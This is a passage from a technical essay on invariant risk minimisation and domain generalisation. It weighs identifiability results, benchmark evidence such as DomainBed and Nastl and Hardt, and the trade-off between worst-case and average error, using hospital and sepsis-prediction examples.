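A developer might hope to measure diversity without identifying the causes and effects. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, express it as a matrix. In their linear model, a shared set of features determines Y, and each environment has its own vector μ of slopes describing how the spurious features respond to Y. They add up the differences between environments:

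F = Σ (μ − μ′)(μ − μ′)ᵀ, summing over pairs of environments

The rank of F is the number of independent directions in which the environments differ. If it equals the number of spurious features, the invariant features are identifiable, apart from exceptional cases. Reaching that rank requires more environments than spurious features, as in the linear result above, because E environments give a rank of at most E − 1. If the environments do not differ at all, no amount of data identifies the invariant features.

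For hospitals A and B, the matrix has rank 1 because the hospitals differ in only one direction, even though there are two markers. Adding the hospital where both markers average 1 raises the rank to 2, while adding the one where both average 0.75 instead leaves it at 1.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the diversity of environments matters more than their number. In their model, if the environments differ in every spurious direction, the number of examples needed from each is proportional to 1/(E × γ²), where E is the number of environments and γ measures how far apart they are. Doubling γ therefore cuts the requirement to a quarter, while doubling E halves it. In their simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the accuracy of feature selection from 20% to 100%. Under a further hypothesis about hard search problems, they prove that in some cases no fast algorithm can find the invariant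 features, even though the data are sufficient to identify them.

The results on images are harder to interpret. When diversity increased from "low" to "high" on three datasets, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by 8 to 23 percentage points for IRM, but also by 13 to 22 points for ERM. On two of the datasets, the high-diversity setting removed the spurious correlation from the training data instead of making it vary between environments. Any method should improve under those conditions, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether IRM makes use of diversity.

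They also suggest a diagnostic that needs no causal graph. For each feature, the developer measures the range of its correlation with the label across environments, then takes the median of these ranges. A low median is a sign that the developer may need data from more varied environments. Zhou and colleagues warn that a high median does not guarantee variation in every direction. In the example, each marker's correlation with the label ranges from 0.45 to 0.71, which indicates some diversity, but their sum does not vary.

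The diagnostic also cannot distinguish a cause whose relationship to Y cannot change from an effect whose mechanism happened not to change. In the earlier regression with two markers, the correlation with Y is 0.71 at every hospital for the cause X and 0.82 at every hospital for the orientation marker, so both ranges are zero. A developer who already knew that the orientation marker was an effect of Y would recognize its range of zero as a warning.

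Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, face the same difficulty. They observe that variables downstream of the response may seem invariant without belonging to its mechanism. Their theorem therefore has separate conditions for sets that omit a true predictor, sets that add a spurious one and sets that do both. When a set adds one spurious variable, the condition is that

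(slope of the variable on Y)² / (variance of its noise)

differs between environments. For the orientation marker this ratio is 1 at all three hospitals, so the theorem does not apply. Calculating the ratio requires no secret information, but knowing that it has to vary for this variable requires knowing that the variable is spurious, which is what the method is supposed to discover.

Another Bayesian method could at least reveal the ambiguity. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, calculate a probability for each set of features:

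P(set | data) ∝ P(set) × Π [pooled P(Y | set) / P(Y | set) in the patient's own environment], multiplying over patients

The probability provably concentrates on the true invariant set if that set is unique, and does so faster when environments differ more. But the invariant set is usually not unique, and in the regression with two markers, four sets are invariant. If the distributions were known exactly, the ratio would be 1 for each of the four, and equal starting probabilities would leave each at 25% however many patients the hospitals supplied. This result is more informative than IRM's single predictor because it shows that the data do not favour X alone over X with the orientation marker, but it does not show which of them is safe.

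### Inferred and constructed environments

Many datasets do not record environments. A developer could infer them by dividing the data into groups, which would also seem to provide as many environments as the developer wants. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this for tables of industrial data in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*. They cluster examples by features that describe the domain, such as operating conditions, and merge small clusters into their neighbours. If the dataset does not mark such features, they cluster on a substitute.

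When groups are formed from the features alone, P(Y | X) is the same in all of them. A flexible model that uses every feature therefore meets IRM's condition and has the lowest error, so IRM discards nothing and returns the same predictor as ERM. Cao and colleagues avoid this outcome by penalizing differences in error between groups, but they assume that P(Y | X) will be the same at deployment. The unreliable markers in the examples above violate that assumption.

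If the groups also depend on the label, P(Y | X) can vary between them, but the choice of groups can then make IRM reject any feature. In the regression with two markers, a developer could separate patients whose orientation marker exceeds their severity from the rest. The relationship between orientation and severity would then differ between the groups, while average severity for a given X would still be X in both, so IRM would discard the orientation marker and keep the cause. But the developer could also separate patients whose severity exceeds X from the rest. If the noise is Gaussian, average severity for a given X would then be X + 0.8 in one group and X − 0.8 in the other, and IRM would reject the cause. An algorithm that chooses the split automatically applies some rule about which relationships to treat as suspect, and that rule replaces the missing list.

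Other methods do without environment labels by stating such a rule openly. In *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025) classify graphs such as molecules. They object that environment labels are expensive and that artificial groupings have their own limitations. Their method searches for the part of each graph whose distribution shifts least. To prove that this part contains the causes of the label, they assume that changes between environments mostly affect the non-causal parts. This may be reasonable for molecules, where a few stable substructures often determine a property. It would be a poor assumption for hospitals that treat very different patients with identical equipment, because the causes of disease would then vary more than the markers on the image.

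### Why checking diversity requires the missing list

According to all these results, the reply from diversity works only if particular mechanisms varied in training. To confirm descendant activation, a developer has to know which variables are effects of Y and check that, for each one, some mechanism between Y and that variable changed. This check produces a list of the mechanism shifts in the training data, and a developer who skips it is relying on an assumption that IRM's output cannot confirm. Even a full list would leave some doubt, because the shifts must also not cancel out, a requirement that Patel concedes is "not empirically checkable".

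The reply is right that diverse environments can replace a list during training, but they cannot replace one when a developer has to justify the result. If the environments varied in all the necessary ways, IRM's full objective could remove a marker that nobody had named, and the predictor would be safer, but the developer could not tell this success from a failure.

Knowing how the environments arose can justify a claim of descendant activation without any analysis of the data. In gene-perturbation experiments, one of the uses Wu and colleagues consider, researchers choose which genes to disturb. If they have disturbed every gene other than the target, they have good grounds for the claim, but those grounds are the laboratory's record of interventions, which is itself a list of shifts.

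### Held-out hospitals and large numbers

A developer might test the predictor on data from a hospital kept out of training. In the regression with two markers, IRM's rule would pass at a held-out hospital with different equipment. But if that hospital used the same protocol as the training hospitals, the developer would not learn whether the rule works under a different protocol.

A developer who checks only accuracy may miss a problem even at a held-out hospital where the relevant mechanism differs. In the classification example, the predictor that combines the invariant feature with the sum of the markers is 91% accurate at A and B. Its accuracy rises to 95% at a held-out hospital where both markers average 1 in sick patients, because the markers are more informative there. The calibration check would detect the problem, since the predictor's probabilities are too cautious at that hospital.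 Failing a check at a held-out hospital is good evidence against a predictor, but passing one is evidence only about the mechanisms that differ there.

Using many environments is a better way to avoid listing shifts, provided that the training hospitals are a random sample of those where the predictor will be used. Suppose 5% of all hospitals use an unusual protocol. A random sample of three hospitals would include none of them 86% of the time, but a sample of 60 would miss them only about 5% of the time. With 60 hospitals, the developer could claim that a shift this common has probably occurred in training, without naming any mechanism.

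Training on a large random sample of hospitals is the most convincing way to replace a list of shifts, but it covers only common shifts, whereas IRM promised to cover every shift outside the mechanism of Y. If there were 20 mechanisms that each differed at 5% of hospitals, a sample of 60 would miss about one of them on average. The sample is also rarely random, because hospitals that share data tend to belong to the same network or to be large teaching hospitals, and it can't include protocols that hospitals haven't yet adopted. Random sampling helps ERM too, because any predictor's average error on a large random sample of held-out hospitals estimates its average error across all hospitals.

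Better evidence would come from changing mechanisms on purpose. Radiologists could image a phantom, an object that imitates the human body, under several protocols and with several scanners, and check whether the predictor's output changes. Researchers could test the reply more widely by training IRM on data from many hospitals, recording each hospital's equipment, protocols and labelling rules but withholding these records from the algorithm. They would then test the predictor at hospitals that differ in the same ways the training hospitals differed from one another, and at hospitals that differ in new ways. If the objection is right, IRM should fail mainly at the second kind of hospital. If IRM held up there as well, while ERM failed, diverse data would have provided protection that no list of the training shifts could explain. Patel's experience suggests that such a study would be difficult,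 since attempts to build a benchmark from real data produced tests that were no longer calibrated.

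## Whether protection is worth its cost

Even a developer who could name every protected shift would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for the protection. In the intensive-care study, the model protected against every detected shift did worse than the unprotected one at all three hospitals. Sceptics argue that this is typical, and that ordinary training on all features does about as well in new environments as any specialised method. They conclude that developers should train the most accurate model they can and test it widely, and that a list of protected shifts matters less.

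### Ordinary training on image benchmarks

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), written by two of the four people who introduced IRM, supplied much of this evidence. It introduced DomainBed, a testbed for methods that learn from several environments and predict in another. Earlier papers had used different networks and tuning procedures, so it was hard to tell whether a gain came from a better method or better tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested ERM, IRM and seven other methods with the same procedure on seven image datasets. They held out each environment in turn, trained on the others with 20 random settings per method, and repeated the study three times, which required training 45,900 networks.

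They also compared three ways of choosing the final settings. A developer can choose by accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments or on an entire training environment withheld from the model. The third way, choosing by accuracy in the test environment, is impossible in practice, but it gives an idea of what better tuning could achieve.

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | ERM, average of 7 datasets | IRM, average of 7 datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
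|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| An unseen training environment | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| The test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. Later work supports this result. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) lists the official DomainBed results for six of the datasets, with ERM at 70.9% and IRM at 70.6%. *ERM++* (2023) reports that ERM outperformed all the recent specialised methods after further tuning. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes from DomainBed that most of the gains reported before that benchmark came from inconsistent evaluation.

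However, the averages hide a severe failure on Colored MNIST. In its three environments, colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. When either of the first two is the test environment, colour predicts opposite labels in the two training environments, so even ERM relies on shape and can reach about 75% accuracy. When the third is the test environment, as in the 2019 experiment, a model that relies on colour is right only 10% of the time. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53%, close to ERM's actual score.

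IRM's 70.2% shows that it can learn to ignore colour. If it scored at most 75% in the two easier tests, it must have scored at least 61% in the reversed one. But IRM learned to ignore colour only when its settings were chosen using the test environment. A developer who chooses settings by accuracy in the training environments will favour models that use colour.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that the worst accuracy across environments remained far below the median after adding a fourth environment where colour matched the label 70% of the time. The gap was much smaller when the added environment mostly reversed the relationship between colour and label.

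### Causal features in tabular data

The failure of one algorithm does not show that causal features are a poor choice. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the features themselves on 16 tasks with real data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They used published research to sort each task's features by causal role. Of the 25 features for diabetes, they judged four to be almost certain causes, including education and former smoking. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features added possible causes, such as obesity, even if diabetes might also affect them. They judged six others, such as high blood pressure, to be effects of diabetes.

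In all 16 tasks, the models that used all features had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new environments, allowing for statistical error. The wider causal set came second. Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less in the new environment with all features than with the causes alone. It fell less with the causes alone only for hospital deaths, where the model predicted the most common outcome for everyone.

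Five tasks included features that were clearly effects of the target, and adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five. This is awkward for defenders of IRM, which is supposed to discard such features.

Nastl and Hardt could run IRM on the eight tasks that had enough training environments. IRM never beat the best ordinary models trained on the wider causal set, and its accuracy was typically between those of models trained on the narrow and wider sets. They suggest that IRM may have found a representation similar to their causal features, or that its predictions may have been weak.

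One reason to expect such results is that the way the target depends on its causes may change between environments. Nastl and Hardt cite evidence that smaller classes helped pupils much more in Tennessee than in California. When the dependence changes like this, a causal predictor has no guarantee of robustness, even though its developer has given up the non-causal features.

They also give a mathematical reason, but it is too broad as stated. They argue that if every environment is a positive reweighting of the others, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, or if the features determine the label. But in the earlier example, the marker appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 20% of those without. A hospital with the opposite percentages is also a positive reweighting, with weights of 0.25 and 4, and its best classifier treats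 the marker as evidence against pneumonia.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) gives two explanations for ERM's success on realistic benchmarks. The training environments usually do not identify the invariant features, and even when they do, those features may predict poorly in the environment where the model is used. The second explanation fits the hospital tasks in Nastl and Hardt's study, where the causal model for predicting deaths had very little information because only five of 7,491 features were selected as causes.

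Nastl and Hardt also compare no protection with nearly full protection. Subbaswamy and colleagues recommend protecting against chosen shifts, which lets a predictor use effects of the target whose mechanisms are stable, but Nastl and Hardt did not test this policy. They acknowledge that their results do not contradict causal theory, and their simulations support the view that causal features do best only when shifts are strong. But they argue that it is up to defenders of causal methods to find real datasets where these methods succeed.

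### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) reply in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks cannot show the value of protection. If an unreliable feature predicts the label in the test environment as it did in training, a model scores higher by using it. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that a test is valid if the associations between such features and the label are reversed or much weaker in the test environment.

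To check whether a benchmark is suitable, researchers train many models and plot each one's accuracy in the training environments against its accuracy in a new one. If the points form a rising line, a pattern called accuracy on the line, the benchmark is probably unsuitable, because a harmful shift would make models that rely more on the unreliable feature do better in training and worse in the new environment. Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading benchmarks and found rising lines in most of them. They recommend datasets in which a real event, such as a pandemic, changed the relationships in the data.

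Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noticed part of the problem in 2020. They wrote that in all their datasets except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably does not affect which label is correct. They also questioned whether the tasks were realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could collect a few labelled cartoons.

This criticism weakens the evidence against protection but does not show that protection works. A sceptic can also reply that if harmful shifts are absent from most datasets that researchers collected from real sources, they may be rare in practice too.

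Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute that inference in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Their algorithm, OODSelect, searches a test set for examples on which the models that did best in training do worst. The MIT LIDS article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that chest X-ray models that were better at diagnosis overall were worse for patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. An algorithm that searches for such examples will probably find some by chance, so the more persuasive finding is that they form medically recognizable groups. A hospital's model could have good average results and still fail one of these groups.

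Specialised methods can help a great deal on benchmarks with strong harmful shifts. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports improvements over ERM of 38.9% on Waterbirds, where the background is misleading, and 49.5% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. But its method used unlabelled data from the test environment, and some other specialised methods did worse than ERM. IRM's gains can be small. In a Colored MNIST experiment by Zhou and colleagues, IRM beat ERM by three points with 500 training examples and by one point with 2,000.

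Large pretrained models add a newer argument to the sceptical view, because a model that has learned from most of the internet may already have seen the supposedly new environment. This can also inflate benchmark results. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticizes DomainBed's protocol for not addressing what pretrained networks may already have learned. In the Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen disputes the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) supports his view, since the best large vision-language model scored 37.9% on its benchmark of misleading associations. Scale had therefore not removed the problem by mid-2025, though the models tested are now more than a year old.

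### Predicting sepsis under new testing policies

The benchmarks sample whatever differences happen to exist between environments. Subbaswamy and colleagues instead specified one shift, in the policy for ordering lactate tests, and simulated it at many strengths in a sepsis experiment with emergency department records. The features were vital signs, age, sex, blood lactate level, and whether a doctor had ordered the lactate test. A test order is a useful sign of sepsis, but ordering policies differ between hospitals.

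They trained four logistic regressions, an unprotected one and one for each of the three kinds of stable predictor:

- The unstable model uses all features and all associations in the training data.
- The conditioning model leaves out the lactate level and the order.
- The interventional model uses all features but gives patients different weights. Each patient's weight is the inverse of the probability of the ordering decision in their case, given sepsis, age and sex. In the weighted data, orders no longer depend on sepsis.
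- The counterfactual model also uses weights, but an algorithm searches for the policy they represent. It alternates between changing the policy to increase the model's error and changing the model to reduce it.

The researchers then compared the models under the 100 simulated ordering policies, across which the effect of sepsis on the log-odds of a test ranges from −6 to 8. When the effect is zero, doctors are equally likely to test otherwise similar patients with and without sepsis.

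All three stable models beat the unstable one when the effect of sepsis on testing was below 1, meaning that sepsis multiplied the odds of a test by less than about 2.7. The counterfactual model's error was nearly constant across policies, and it had the lowest worst-case error of the four models. But the interventional model's worst-case error was only slightly higher, and its error fell noticeably when the effect was positive. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the interventional model might be preferable on average.

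The policies at the negative end are stress tests. At −6, sepsis divides the odds of a test by about 400, and it is hard to imagine a hospital that avoids testing its sickest patients. Positive effects are much more plausible, and the interventional model improved under those policies. The simulations also follow the researchers' causal graph, so they cannot reveal a mistake in it.

### The theorem behind the counterfactual model

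These results used the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (coded as 0 or 1), which can't exceed 1. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, has no upper limit, so a confident mistake can produce an extremely large loss. When Subbaswamy and colleagues evaluated the same models by log loss, the counterfactual model did worse than the interventional one.

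The theorem describes a game between a developer and an opponent. The developer chooses an environment and uses the best predictor for it, and the opponent then chooses the environment in which to test that predictor. Both must choose from a set of environments that differ only in the marked mechanism. If the measure of error is bounded, the developer should choose the environment whose best predictor has the largest error. That predictor's error will then be no larger in any environment the opponent can choose.

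An example adapted from the paper's appendix shows how this works. Half of all patients are ill, and a nurse marks each patient as ill or healthy. Auditors later flag every wrong mark and half of the correct ones. The nurses' accuracy, a, varies between hospitals, but the auditors' rule does not. A predictor sees the mark and whether it was flagged. An unflagged mark must be correct, while a flagged mark is correct with probability a/(2 − a).

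Suppose the training hospital's nurses are 90% accurate. The ordinary predictor then gives a flagged mark an 82% chance of being correct. The interventional predictor treats marks as unrelated to illness, as if the nurses were 50% accurate, so it gives the same mark a 33% chance. The counterfactual predictor gives it a 41% chance, because the hardest accuracy under the Brier score is 58.6%.

| Predictor | Brier score where nurses are 100% accurate | 90% | 50% | 0% |
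|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.017 | 0.082 | 0.343 | 0.669 |
| Interventional | 0.222 | 0.211 | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| Counterfactual | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.172 |

The counterfactual predictor has the lowest worst-case error. But if every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the interventional predictor has a slightly lower average error, 0.167. Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same pattern in the sepsis data.

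The hardest accuracy in the example also depends on the measure of error. It is 58.6% under the Brier score but about 55% under log loss. The predictor trained for 55% has a worst-case log loss of 0.48, compared with 0.53 for the one trained for 58.6%. A developer who wants the lowest worst-case error must therefore choose the measure before training, and the choice should reflect how serious different mistakes are.

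### Average and worst-case error

Suppose nurses are 90% accurate at four out of five hospitals and 50% accurate at the fifth. The ordinary predictor's average error is 0.134 and the counterfactual predictor's is 0.172, so ordinary training would do better on a benchmark that sampled these hospitals. But at the fifth hospital, the ordinary predictor's error is twice the counterfactual predictor's.

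The theoretical literature makes a similar distinction. According to *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022), most theory follows an early formulation of the problem, while IRM belongs to a smaller group of works that try to limit the error in the worst new environment. The sceptics' results and the sepsis experiment are therefore compatible, because DomainBed and Nastl and Hardt's study measure performance in environments that researchers happened to have, while the sepsis experiment measures it under one named shift, including extreme versions.

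The sceptics are right that a developer can estimate average error without naming any mechanism, and broad testing can reveal that some hospitals have high errors. But the fifth hospital needs to know that it is one of them. Its managers may know how accurate their nurses are, which helps only if someone has told them that the predictor relies on the nurses' marks. If the shift has been named, a new hospital can judge whether its errors are likely to be high.

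Average error is the right criterion when a model will serve many sites, the test sites are a representative sample of them, and mistakes are easy to correct as they appear. A statistics agency that predicts unemployment across many regions could accept a poor result in one region if the overall estimate improved. Worst-case error matters more when a single failure could cause serious harm, nobody will see the local results in time, and a known mechanism could plausibly change a lot. A sepsis alarm is an example if hospitals plan to change their testing policies. Nastl and Hardt mention two other candidates for causal methods, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting hospital deaths after a change of clinical information system.

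### Data that would settle a particular case

A developer who has named a shift can work out how large it must be for protection to reduce error. In the example with nurses, the ordinary predictor beats both alternatives when the nurses' accuracy is above about 76%. If an audit found accuracies between 80% and 95% at all the intended hospitals, protection would only increase the error. If one hospital's nurses were 60% accurate, the ordinary predictor's error there would be 0.278, and the developer would have to weigh that against its lower error at the other hospitals.

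For the sepsis model, the equivalent audit would record how often each hospital orders lactate tests for patients with and without sepsis, among patients of the same age and sex. The developer could then reweight the existing data to match each hospital and compare the four models on the reweighted data. The audit would also show whether the strongly negative effects in the simulations ever occur.

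If the hospital is already known, a small number of its own labelled cases may be enough. Kostin and colleagues study linear regression with plentiful training data and a list of candidate predictors, each invariant if a certain assumption about the shift is true. They prove that, if the distribution of the features does not change too much, the number of labelled cases needed to find the best candidate is roughly proportional to

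log(number of candidates) / (difference in error between the best candidate and the next best)

Comparing the candidates directly on the new cases may require a number of cases proportional to the inverse square of the difference. A difference one tenth as large would then require 100 times as many cases, while the paper's method would require ten times as many. The paper also proves that no method can do substantially better than this, so differences that are too small for the number of new cases available cannot be exploited.

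In the regression with two markers, the errors of X alone and (X + O)/2 differ by 0.5 under the familiar protocol and by 2.5 under the reversed one. These differences are large, so we could choose the better predictor using relatively few labelled patients. When a difference is too small to detect, choosing the wrong predictor increases the error only slightly.

This makes an exact list of protected shifts less important for a hospital that can test the model on its own labelled cases before relying on it. But those cases reflect conditions at the hospital when it collected them. If the protocol later changed, only someone who knew that the predictor used orientation would have reason to test it again.
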